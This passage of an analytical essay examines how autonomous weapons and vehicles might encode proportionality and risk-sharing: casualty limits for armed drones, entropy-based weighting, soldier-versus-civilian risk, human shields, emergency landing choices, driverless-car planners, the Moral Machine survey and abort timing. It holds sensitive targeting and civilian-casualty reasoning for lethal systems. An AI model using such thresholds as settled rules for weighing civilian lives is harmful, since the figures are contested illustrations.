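There is a good argument for measuring civilian harm by expected deaths alone. About 1,000 people would die in 1,000 attacks that each kill one person, and about as many in 1,000 attacks that each have a 2% chance of killing fifty. It makes no difference to the victims whether they die one at a time or in groups of fifty. Squaring the number of deaths in each attack makes fifty deaths in one attack count fifty times as much as one death in each of fifty attacks, which is difficult to defend.

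However, the argument depends on the 2 per cent being right. A tester would need 149 independent trials without a disaster to claim, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the chance is no higher than 2 per cent. If the true chance is 6 per cent, the expected harm is three deaths instead of one. The attacks may also not be independent. If they all rely on a map that leaves out some fuel stores, the disasters will occur together.

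A commander who orders one such attack will probably see nobody die, but the software makes this decision many times, just as it applies the certainty threshold many times. About twenty of every 1,000 attacks would be disasters, so the rule ought to count every possible result, however unlikely. A separate limit on the chance of a disaster would give some protection against bad estimates. Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, because a 0.9 per cent chance of fifty deaths would pass the limit in the table.

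### Weights from information theory

If people disagree about how much weight civilian harm should have, one option is to derive the weight from data. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes a way to do this. The method is mainly for testing weapons in simulations that are too numerous for people to judge one by one. A commander would then choose among a few options. But the paper adds that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire.

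Their example has two kinds of scenario. Protecting friendly forces matters more in scenario 1, and scenario 2 is more ethically complex. The weapon gets scores for force protection and proportionality in each scenario, and a higher proportionality score means that an attack is more acceptable. In scenario 1, the weapon averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality. In scenario 2, it averages 8 for force protection and 10 for proportionality. The question is how to combine these scores into a ranking of where to use the weapon.

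The method looks at how much each score varies between simulation runs. For force protection the variance is 7 in scenario 1 and 2.5 in scenario 2, so the two scenarios have 74 and 26 per cent of the total. For proportionality the variances are 1 and 4, or 20 and 80 per cent. The software then calculates the entropy of each pair, a measure of how evenly the total is spread:

$$E=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

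Here $p_i$ is the share of scenario $i$. The entropy is 0.83 for force protection and 0.72 for proportionality. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46. A second method compares the entropies with each other. A third measures how far the shares differ from what a human expert expected.

| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
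|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison of entropies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Distance from the expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The first two methods favour using the weapon in scenario 1, and the third favours using it in scenario 2. Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement matters. But the third method gives proportionality a high weight because the expert's expected shares, 10 and 90 per cent, differed from the simulated shares, 20 and 80 per cent, not because the expert thought proportionality important. If the expert had predicted the simulated shares exactly, the weight of proportionality would have fallen to zero.

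The reasoning behind the weights is also doubtful. Akay and colleagues argue that casualties should have less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they don't help to tell the options apart. That makes sense for ranking attacks when one of them has to happen. But if five possible strikes would each kill about twenty people, those deaths are a strong reason not to strike at all, so a weapon that must decide whether to fire has to take them into account.

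Akay and colleagues say that a score with a similar variance in every scenario should get a low weight, but the entropy formula gives such a score the highest weight possible, because entropy is highest when the shares are equal.

They acknowledge that their weights aren't the same as a person's view of what matters. They assume that a decision maker has already approved the scales, so that the range of each score reflects its moral importance. If someone doubled the proportionality scale, the entropy weights would stay the same, but the averages would become 8 and 20, and scenario 2 would win by 13.52 to 11.78. Any moral authority the result has therefore comes from the person who chose the scales, because the variance in a simulation can't establish how much a death should count.

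### Harm and advantage have no common unit

All these designs put civilian lives and military gains on scales that a computer can compare. Many lawyers and philosophers doubt that this can be done. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, accepts much of the objection. He asks whether maiming five people is better than killing one, and whether saving Notre Dame would be worth a life. Reasonable answers can differ by a factor of ten or more, and an exact answer would seem absurd.

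When an attack saves lives directly, military advantage and civilian harm can both be measured in lives. Zając discusses an American captain whose unit was under fire and had two wounded men. The captain fired missiles at a house he knew had a mother and child inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that an army should trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. On that view, the attack was acceptable if the two men would otherwise have died, but it would have been wrong if the house had held two mothers with two children each. Such clear cases are rare, however. Destroying a supply truck, for example, doesn't save a known number of people.

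Zając points out that sorting harm and advantage into levels only replaces arguments about what counts as "excessive" with arguments about what counts as "moderate" or "substantial". He thinks both Arkin's table and a simpler one by another author, with three levels of harm and three of advantage, have this weakness.

He replies to the sceptics that rough limits are enough. He agrees with the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck that nobody can state that a factory is "worth x civilians". But he thinks almost everyone would call a hundred civilian deaths excessive for one tank, and would accept one death in most circumstances. If nobody could make even such broad judgements, human commanders couldn't apply the proportionality rule either.

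That answers the claim that any number is meaningless, but it leaves a wide gap between one and a hundred. One officer might accept two deaths for a tank and another ten, and both may legally count as reasonable commanders. Programming either officer's limit into the software would apply it to every drone. It is safer to program the lower figure. This fits a stricter standard by Haque, which Zając discusses, that soldiers should hold back from any attack that isn't clearly proportionate. For the truck, the software could compare the highest plausible harm with the lowest plausible advantage. If both are 3, the ratio is 1, which rules out the strike because it exceeds the limit of 0.25, even though the central estimate of 0.22 did not.

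### Dividing the work between people and software

Zając splits the proportionality judgement into three parts: estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Different people already do these jobs in large headquarters. He proposes that software should estimate the harm and that people should do the other two jobs before launch. Chapa argues that armed forces have a moral duty to improve commanders' predictions of the good and harm an attack will do, which offers some support for using software to estimate harm.

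For an important target such as a bridge, senior officers would set a limit on civilian casualties for that strike. For common targets such as tanks, they would set a limit per tank destroyed in a given sector and revise it every few days. The drone would estimate the civilian casualties and attack only if the estimate was below the limit. Where there are no civilians, as in much naval and air combat, it wouldn't need a limit.

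Estimating civilian harm requires moral judgement as well as physics, because somebody has to decide which harms to count. Zając describes the estimate as physics rather than ethics, but he also says that it must include people who die because a strike cut off their electricity. He would have staff list power stations and similar sites in advance, so people would make part of the moral judgement while preparing the estimate.

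Military advantage raises a different difficulty, because it depends on the rest of the campaign. One tank may hardly matter unless it is blocking the only road for an offensive, which a drone has no way of detecting. The lawyer Marcus Wagner objects that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar station at a particular moment. Zając answers that commanders can do so a limited time ahead, as they must whenever they fire artillery or torpedoes that take a while to arrive. How far ahead depends on the target, since a rail link will probably still be important tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may stop mattering within an hour. A programmer can give each limit an expiry time, after which the drone may no longer attack.

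Zając would set price tags by counting only the basic advantage of destroying a piece of equipment, ignoring any extra value it has in the local situation. He expects this to make drones more cautious than human crews. He is right about working tanks in enemy hands, but destroying an abandoned tank brings much less advantage. If three in ten "tanks" in a sector are dummies, the average advantage of destroying one is three-tenths lower, and the price tag should be lower too.

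Setting a limit on civilian deaths for each target can also produce a total that nobody would have approved. If each of 200 drones is allowed to cause one civilian death to destroy one tank, the commander has accepted up to 200 expected deaths. The last tanks may be worth far less than the first because the enemy has already lost the battle. Zając notes that programmers could make a target's value depend on how many have already been destroyed. The drones would then need to share a count, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming their radios. A commander could avoid the need for a shared count by dividing a fixed total of allowed civilian deaths among the drones before launch.

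### Logical limits and human judgement

Another objection to machine ethics comes from mathematical logic. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. It is therefore possible to construct dilemmas that no machine can always solve. For example, a bomb's computer could be set to detonate it if a certain program ever stops. Whether a drone should risk lives to destroy the bomb depends on whether that program will stop, and no software can give the right answer for every program an enemy might write.

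People can't solve every such case either, and a weapon doesn't need to, because it can stop calculating after a second and hold fire. The governor's rules are short combinations of statements that are each true or false, which a computer can always evaluate. The harder problem in practice is determining whether each statement is true, for example whether the people in the cemetery are soldiers.

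A more practical worry, raised by Dorsey (2025) in *Proportionality under Pressure*, is that AI tools may reduce proportionality to a calculation and weaken commanders' ability to reason about the situation in front of them. She sees the old casualty cut-off value as part of the same trend and fears that the speed and scale of AI will make the effects worse. She writes about software that advises people, but the concern is at least as strong for an autonomous drone, because no one is there to notice when a number makes no sense in the circumstances.

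Zając thinks that rules drafted in advance can be humane. Hospitals use them for triage, and health authorities used them to distribute COVID vaccines instead of leaving the choice to each local doctor. He also doubts that on-the-spot judgement is as good as its defenders suggest. Commanders tend to overrate the advantage of their own plans and to value their troops above enemy civilians. Pilots may lower a harm estimate to fit the limit because they want a strike to go ahead, a motive that software lacks.

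Triage is an imperfect comparison because its rules divide help among patients whom the staff are trying to save, whereas a limit on civilian harm permits an army to kill people who would otherwise be left alone. The people who set the limit also benefit from setting it high. Dorsey's concern is easier to meet if officers have to record why they chose a limit and what would make it wrong, such as a market day or a new shelter nearby. The software could then cancel an attack if it detected any of those conditions, even if the expected harm was within the limit. It would still miss whatever the officers had not thought of, so a limit is easier to defend for tanks in open country than for a truck parked beside a clinic.

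## Weighing harm to one person against harm to another

A limit on civilian deaths restricts how much harm an attack may do, but it doesn't determine who should bear the danger. An army can often protect civilians by putting its own soldiers at more risk. A failing delivery drone may have to expose either many people to a small risk or one person to a large one.

### Soldiers' risk and civilians' risk

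Suppose a patrol is taking fire from a house where a family lives. Artillery would kill the gunmen and probably three family members, without endangering any soldier. Storming the house would probably kill one family member and one soldier. If both attacks are proportionate, the patrol still has to decide whether to accept the probable death of one soldier to save two more civilians.

In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and general Amos Yadlin published a doctrine for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. In places the state does not control, it gives the safety of the state's soldiers priority over that of uninvolved foreigners. Kasher and Yadlin reasoned that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a strong reason to endanger him. They did not think the terrorists' choice to hide among civilians was such a reason.

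The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009, after a war in Gaza. They imagined Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, fighting from among captives who are Israelis in one version and foreigners in others. They held that the Israeli army should be equally careful in every version. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* states the general principle that a commander should accept only as much harm to civilians as he would if they were citizens of his own state. Margalit and Walzer added that soldiers must accept some risk themselves to show that they intend to spare civilians.

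In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin protested that Margalit and Walzer had misdescribed their views, and called the proposed norms "wrong and dangerous". In Walzer's later view, everyone accepted that soldiers must take the risks their mission requires, and the remaining disagreement was only about extra risk. Walzer would sometimes require soldiers to take extra risk for the sake of civilians, while he understood Kasher and Yadlin to require none in conditions like those in Gaza. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, add a third view, held by the philosopher David Luban, that soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal value.

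A programmer could express the dispute as a disagreement about $k$, the number of civilian lives that count as much as one soldier's. Storming the house saves two civilians but loses one soldier, so it is the better choice if $k$ is below 2. On Luban's view, $k$ is 1, so the patrol should storm the house. If the army may not ask soldiers to take any extra risk, $k$ is in effect infinite, and the patrol should call in the artillery.

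The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes a choice between placing risk on combatants, non-combatants or the mission. It objects that the traditional emphasis on sparing civilians can leave soldiers bearing all the risk. With a drone, an army can often place the risk on the aircraft instead. The drone can fly lower for a better look, or wait under fire until a family has left. Kasher and Yadlin's reason for protecting the attacker does not apply to a machine, because it has no life to lose.

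However, troops nearby may depend on the drone. Suppose it is guarding a patrol, and the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of shooting it down if it flies low enough to check a house. If losing the drone would add 0.5 expected deaths among the soldiers, the check would add 0.05. If the check would also prevent 0.2 expected civilian deaths, the drone should make it unless one soldier's life counts for more than four civilians' lives. Once the patrol is back at base, the same check endangers nobody on the drone's side.

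Programmers should therefore make the value of the drone's survival depend on who needs the drone at the time. For most of a flight, that value may be little more than the price of a replacement.

### Human shields

A defender can also shift risk onto civilians by placing them around a target as human shields. The American procedure for estimating harm counts shields differently depending on whether they are willing. In the 2009 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out these rules:

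| Status of the shield | Protected from attack? | Included in the casualty estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | No | No |
| Forced | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown | Yes | Yes |

In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff added "unwitting" shields, people the enemy has tricked into being there, and gave them the same protection as forced shields. That edition also lets analysts leave out shields if a different weapon or method of attack would keep them safe.

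The rule makes the estimate depend heavily on a judgement about motive. If twenty people are standing on the roof of an ammunition store and a strike would kill them all, the estimate is twenty deaths if the enemy forced them there and zero if they volunteered.

One objection is that civilians lose protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, and volunteering as a shield may not count as that. Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross counts it as direct participation only when shields physically obstruct an attack. People who block a road in front of tanks do this, but people on a roof cannot stop a missile. On that view, hardly any voluntary shields would lose their protection from attack by an armed drone.

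Some experts think human shields lose their protection as civilians even if they pose only a legal obstacle, meaning that the attack would be disproportionate if they counted as civilians. This reasoning is close to circular, because the shields obstruct the attack only if the law protects them, and obstructing it is supposed to end that protection.

Even if the rule is right in principle, an attacker can rarely apply it. The 2015 edition recommends studying people's movements over time to find out whether shields are willing. But someone who returns to the same roof every evening may be protecting the weapons, living in the building or obeying a threat. Just Security cites the scholar Janina Dill's point that attackers often cannot know whether people are near a target voluntarily and intend to shield it.

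Software can make this worse if it treats willingness as a probability. If it calculates a 70 per cent chance that each of the twenty people is a volunteer, it might count only six expected deaths. The 2009 rule requires it to count all twenty, because their status is unknown. A drone's software should count every shield as a civilian, since it will almost never have good evidence that someone volunteered.

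The opposing argument is that counting harm to human shields in full rewards the side that uses them, because an enemy can make an ammunition store immune from attack by surrounding it with enough people. Just Security also published a defence of discounting harm to shields, based on the maxim that nobody should gain legal rights from a wrongful act.

The Pentagon has moved between these positions. Its June 2015 Law of War Manual seemed to imply that harm to shields could never make an attack disproportionate. Under the December 2016 revision, it could, but commanders were allowed to consider the enemy's responsibility when judging harm to voluntary shields. Just Security objected that the enemy's responsibility for putting people on the roof does not reduce the attacker's responsibility for choosing to kill them. Discounting the shields' deaths might discourage the future use of shields,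 but the proportionality rule counts only concrete and direct military gains.

That reply is strongest for forced shields, who would die for someone else's crime. It is weaker for a volunteer who could leave at any time, though an attacker seldom knows that a shield is there by choice.

Commentators also disagreed about what the 2016 revision meant. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields* reported that neither forced nor voluntary shields would be considered to be taking part in the fighting. *No Good Options Against ISIS Barbarism* suggested that the revision might support more aggressive force against those who use shields. The manual's 2023 presumption of civilian status gives commanders another reason to count harm to shields whose motives are unclear.

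### Where a failing drone should land

When a delivery drone loses a motor, its software has to limit the danger to people below. For each place the drone could reach, the software can estimate expected deaths as

$$D=\sum_j q_j\,n_j\,k_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the chance that the drone comes down in patch $j$ of ground, which depends on wind, height and the remaining motors. The average number of people it would hit there, $n_j$, depends on how crowded the ground is and how large an area the drone sweeps as it falls. In a crowd with one person per 50 square metres, a drone that sweeps five square metres would hit 0.1 people on average. The chance that a person who is hit dies from the impact, $k_j$, depends on the drone's weight and speed. A parachute that halves the speed cuts the energy of the impact to a quarter.

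The estimate of harm for a landing site has to include the risk to people along the route, because the drone may not get there. Suppose a drone has lost one motor above a car park, and an empty field lies beyond a busy street. A controlled landing in the car park has a 2 per cent chance of hitting someone and a 10 per cent chance of killing a person it hits, which gives 0.002 expected deaths. If the drone heads for the field, there is a 5 per cent chance that a second motor fails above the street. It would then hit 0.4 people on average, with a 60 per cent chance of killing each, which gives 0.012 expected deaths, six times as many as landing in the car park.

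### One large risk or many small ones

Now suppose the drone can reach only two sites. Site A is a sports ground with 100 people on it, and site B is a small garden with one gardener.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100 | 1 |
| Risk of death for each person | 0.1% | 8% |
| Expected deaths | 0.1 | 0.08 |

A program that minimises total risk chooses the garden, and a program that minimises the highest risk to any individual chooses the sports ground.

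The argument for the garden is that it saves lives in the long run. If 1,000 drones faced this choice, about 100 people would die if they all landed at sites like the sports ground, compared with about 80 at sites like the garden. Someone who knew they would be one of the 101 people, but not which one, would also prefer the garden, because their chance of dying would be about 0.079 per cent, compared with 0.099 per cent if the drone landed at the sports ground.

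The argument for landing on the sports ground is that each person bears their own risk, not an average. The gardener can object to an 8 per cent chance of death, while nobody on the sports ground faces more than 0.1 per cent. But this argument leads to terrible results if applied without limit. If 10,000 people were on the sports ground, each still at 0.1 per cent risk, the expected number of deaths would be ten, and the program would still land the drone there to protect one gardener.

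A program can combine the two aims by scoring each site as its expected deaths plus a weight, $w$, times the highest individual risk, and choosing the site with the lower score. Site A scores $0.1+0.001w$ and site B scores $0.08+0.08w$, so the program chooses A when $w$ is above about 0.25. With 10,000 people at A, the program chooses A only when $w$ is above about 125. A moderate weight therefore protects the gardener in the first case without accepting 10 expected deaths in the second.

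The sports ground (site A) seems the better choice because the estimates are rough. If the camera has overcounted and there are really 79 people, site A has the lower total risk as well. A counting error could easily explain why B has fewer expected deaths, but no plausible error would explain an eightyfold difference in individual risk.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the ranking of paths for driverless cars also depends on the measure of risk and the acceptable level of risk, so no path is best in every respect. One of its settings in effect caps the probability of a collision at 0.1 per cent. The same cap on each person's risk of death would only just allow site A and would rule out site B.

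An armed drone may have to choose between two directions of attack, one that puts a taxi driver at high risk and another that puts a clinic full of patients at low risk. The standard American casualty estimate adds up expected casualties, so it would favour endangering the driver.

Route planning can protect the gardener better than any rule for emergencies. If the company makes 10,000 flights a year over her house, one in 100,000 fails there, every failing drone lands in her garden, and she is always outdoors, her chance of dying this way is 0.8 per cent a year. The company can estimate this risk before the first flight and choose another route.

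### A planner that spreads risk between road users

The most fully specified civilian method for dividing risk is a driving program by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, a preprint that a journal published in 2023. At each moment, the program works through four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user.
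2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level that has any paths.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and starts again.

A car may stay behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the maximum acceptable risk. If no valid path remains, the program no longer considers comfort or progress, only risk.

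Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users may go, which gives the probability. For harm, Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to estimate the chance of a serious injury from speed, mass, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle hit. A crash harms people mainly by suddenly changing their speed, and for the first of two colliding road users that change is

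$$u\,\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2},\qquad\text{with}\quad u^2=v_1^2-2v_1v_2\cos\alpha+v_2^2$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed, $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions of travel, and $u$ is how fast the two are moving relative to each other. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. The harm model also has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for people without that protection.

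The program then divides risk according to four principles:

| Principle | Effect on the cost of a path |
|---|---|
| Total risk ($J_B$) | Adds the average risk across all road users |
| Equality ($J_E$) | Adds the average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Priority for the worst-off ($J_M$) | Adds the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a chosen power |
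| Responsibility ($J_R$) | Subtracts part of the risk to people who caused the danger |

The combined formula is

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

where each $w$ is a weight. (The preprint prints $J_B$ again in place of $J_R$ at the end, which would cancel the first term, but the text makes the intended formula clear.)

With equal weights and nobody to blame, this formula would send the failing drone to the sports ground (site A). Site A has a higher average risk across the 101 people than site B (0.099 per cent against 0.079 per cent), but a much smaller average difference in risk between pairs of people (0.002 per cent against 0.158 per cent). The greatest possible harm is a death at either site, so it doesn't affect the choice.

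The equality principle can also make one person worse off without benefiting anyone. Suppose one path puts two cyclists at risks of 1 and 3 per cent, and another puts both at 3 per cent. Adding the average risk to the difference in risk gives 4 for the first path (2 + 2) and 3 for the second (3 + 0). If the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, the program selects the second, which triples one cyclist's risk without reducing the other's. Replacing the difference in risk with the highest individual risk would fix this, because the first path would then have the lower total (5 rather than 6).

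The responsibility principle has a more serious problem. Geisslinger and colleagues want the car to give somewhat less weight to a pedestrian who deliberately runs in front of it, but never to benefit from endangering that person. In the preprint's formula, however, the total-risk term is an average over road users and the responsibility term is a sum. With five road users, a pedestrian's risk adds one-fifth of its value to a path's penalty. If the pedestrian is half responsible, the program subtracts half of that risk. Unless the other terms outweigh this, the program rates a path as better the more dangerous it is for the pedestrian. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users would correct the error.

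Even a corrected formula would require the car to know who is to blame. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a person who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing for their life. The harm of misjudging blame seems large compared with the benefit of discouraging people from stepping in front of cars for fun.

The designers tested the program with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car, so the test could not have exposed the error in that term.

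Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical version greatly reduced the danger to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk stayed close to the selfish version's. In the simulated crashes, total harm broadly followed the same pattern, but the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk model. The crashes are a more independent check than the risk scores, because the program was designed to reduce those scores.

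### Risk as other drivers see it

The planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the car. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that other road users may have much less information. When a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show plenty of room, but the other driver has had no warning. They also cite a published comment arguing that the principles in Geisslinger's planner can conflict.

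Their program estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move, and calculates the risk from that person's side as well as the car's. They ran it in 683 scenarios with three settings. The egoistic setting minimised risk from the car's side, the altruistic one minimised risk from the other road users' side, and the collective one minimised the average of the two.

The collective setting raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with the egoistic setting, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited. The collective car could also be more assertive, merging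 into a narrower gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements.

These results show that a car can trade a little of its own safety for more of other people's, at least by the program's own estimates. But Tolksdorf and colleagues had to assign the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. A real driver who is surprised might brake and cause a collision, or might only be annoyed. A program that treats both as risk needs evidence about how often each happens.

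Researchers have also applied the idea to cars that learn by trial and error. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), an "ethical" driver learns to reduce everyone's risk and avoid large differences in risk, while a "selfish" one learns to reduce only its own risk.

Someone still has to choose the weights for total risk and inequality. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* gives an example with four road users. One path has a total risk of 0.32 and an inequality score of 0.66. Another has a slightly lower total risk, 0.31, but an inequality score of 0.85 because one person bears most of the risk. The car should take the second path only if total risk has more than 19 times the weight of inequality. Most people would probably reject that path immediately, so examples like this can help a programmer test whether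 a set of weights is reasonable.

### The Moral Machine and the German rules

One way to choose the weights is to ask the public. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes. On each screen, the visitor chose between two outcomes, such as continuing and killing three pedestrians or swerving and killing two passengers. The victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Some were pets, and some pedestrians were crossing illegally.

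According to *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, the site collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and regions. Most people preferred to save humans, to save more lives and to save the young. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who ran the survey, reported in 2018 that these preferences varied in strength between cultures. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included Japan. People in more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the greater number, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

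An ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry had already ruled out acting on some of the preferences the survey measured. Its 20 rules for automated driving, published in 2017, prohibit software from choosing between people in an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Under these rules, a car must not favor a child over an adult because of age, no matter how many people would want it to.

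This rule has a drawback, because age affects how badly people are hurt as well as how much sympathy they receive. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, so a program that ignores age will underestimate the danger to older people. Geisslinger and colleagues accept this and leave personal features out of their harm model. That seems right, since a car's estimate of someone's age may be wrong, and a program that can recognise old people in order to protect them could as easily be programmed to sacrifice them, as the majority in the Moral Machine study preferred. Distinguishing a cyclist from someone in a car is different, because it depends on physical protection and not on who the person is.

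The commission also forbade weighing victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The two statements are compatible if the policy lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger. They are harder to reconcile once the drone's camera has detected one gardener and 100 people on a sports ground. Another part of the rule forbids those who create the risk from sacrificing uninvolved people. This would stop a car from swerving onto a pavement to save its passengers, but it doesn't help the drone choose, because everyone below it is uninvolved.

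### What surveys can justify

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent the world's population. Even in a representative sample, the majority could be wrong. If most people preferred to save a rich person over a poor one, that would be evidence of prejudice and not a reason to program that preference into cars. *A Study of Common Principles* also cites research in which most people preferred to buy cars that put their own passengers first, even though many approve of cars that save the most lives. A programmer who wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose between these preferences.

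The survey's descriptions of crashes were also misleading, because visitors knew exactly who would die. Real software has only probabilities, and it affects them long before a crash. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, cite a Google patent in which a car moves away from a truck on one side even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other. That movement shifts risk from one person to another even if nobody dies. Krügel and Uhl accept that some collisions are certain if a situation occurs a million times, but a choice between certain deaths still leaves out the trade-off between the probability of a crash and its severity.

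In experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people were more likely to save pedestrians as the pedestrians' risk of injury rose, and they often saved them even when the driver's risk was higher.

Krügel and Uhl studied judgments about everyday driving risk in a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant used a slider with 99 positions to place a driverless car between two other vehicles. The middle position gave the lowest chance of any collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by roughly two positions for each extra passenger. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash so that a crash, if it happened, would be likely to kill fewer people.

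Participants did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the driverless car, although this raised their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92 per cent knew that the middle was safest for them, so confusion does not explain the result. People may be more willing to accept a small risk to themselves for the sake of others than a certain death. But participants had nothing to lose by moving an imaginary car, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants who lose money when their car crashes.

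They also defend a role for surveys in setting the rules. People judge more fairly before they know which vehicle they will be in, and a program trained on the judgements of a representative sample could count as a form of public agreement. This argument supports surveys about small, shared risks better than surveys about whom to kill, because nearly everyone who uses the roads both imposes such risks and benefits from the same rules. It is weaker for the delivery drone. If most of a town votes for cheap deliveries and the emergency landing site is always the same garden, the garden's owner bears the risk of everyone else's deliveries.

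## Acting while the situation changes

The estimates behind an attack can go out of date before it ends, so an attack that was sound at launch can be wrong by the time the missile arrives. Suppose a missile needs 40 seconds to reach the truck near the clinic. In that time, a person walking at normal speed covers about 56 metres, almost the whole distance from the clinic to the truck. If the truck pulls away at 50 kilometres an hour, it travels about 550 metres, perhaps from an empty road into a crowded market.

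In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) observes that most modern weapons leave a gap in time and space between a decision and its effect. Autonomous weapons can make this gap much larger and add further choices within it. The Lieber Institute article describes a hypothetical weapon that circles over 100 square miles for 24 hours, looking for tanks. It may find one in an open field or on a city street, and the commander who launched it won't know which.

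A target's legal status can change too, for example when a soldier surrenders or a bridge stops carrying ammunition, so a clear picture at launch gives limited assurance. If people walk into the hazard area independently, at an average rate of one every 40 seconds, the chance that nobody enters during a 40-second flight is about 37 per cent.

### Observing, updating and cancelling

A drone that can still change course should repeat its decision until it no longer can. The control cycle has four steps:

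1. Observe the target, the people nearby and the drone's own position.
2. Update the probability that the target is lawful and the expected harm at the predicted moment of impact.
3. Compare both with the limits people set before launch.
4. Continue the attack, wait or abort, then start again.

The second step has to account for who may soon be in the hazard area, so the estimate should include a taxi driving towards the truck even if the taxi is still outside that area. Tracking software alone doesn't do this, because it only follows a shape from one frame to the next, and it can do that equally accurately whether the truck is entering a crowd or on an empty road.

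A small change can require a drone to abort an attack. Suppose the certainty threshold is 90 per cent, and the drone calculates a 92 per cent probability that a man is an enemy soldier. He then moves his arms, and the drone calculates a 3 per cent probability that he is surrendering. The probability that he is a lawful target falls to 0.92 × 0.97, or about 89 per cent, so the drone must break off. Soldiers who learn this may raise their arms whenever they hear a drone. The army would lose some attacks that way, but the soldiers would not be firing while their arms were raised.

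A duty to cancel an attack is useful only while cancelling is physically possible. Suppose a drone diving at 40 metres per second needs 80 metres to pull out, so nobody can stop the attack in the final two seconds. Suppose also that video reaches the operator one second late, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes half a second to reach the drone. These delays add three seconds, so the operator cannot respond to anything that happens in the last five seconds before impact. Onboard software that needs 0.2 seconds can respond to events until 2.2 seconds before impact. For the nearly three seconds in between, only the software can react to someone arriving.

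A child running at four metres per second covers about nine metres in those last 2.2 seconds, so the harm estimate should include anyone within nine metres of the hazard area as well as the people inside it.

Aborting can also hurt people, because the drone has to go somewhere with its explosives. It can reach fewer places as it dives, and soon there may be people in all of them. A sensible rule is to let the drone begin a dive only if it has a safe place to divert to, and any abort should come while the drone can still reach that place.

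The software also needs a rule for brief detection errors. If it checks 20 frames a second for eight seconds and each frame has an independent 1 per cent chance of showing a person who isn't there, at least one false detection will occur in about 80 per cent of dives. Requiring a detection in two consecutive frames would prevent most of these needless aborts and delay a necessary one by only a twentieth of a second. Real errors often persist from frame to frame, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. Requiring many consecutive detections would be dangerous, since a person running between parked cars may be visible only briefly.

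### When the link is lost

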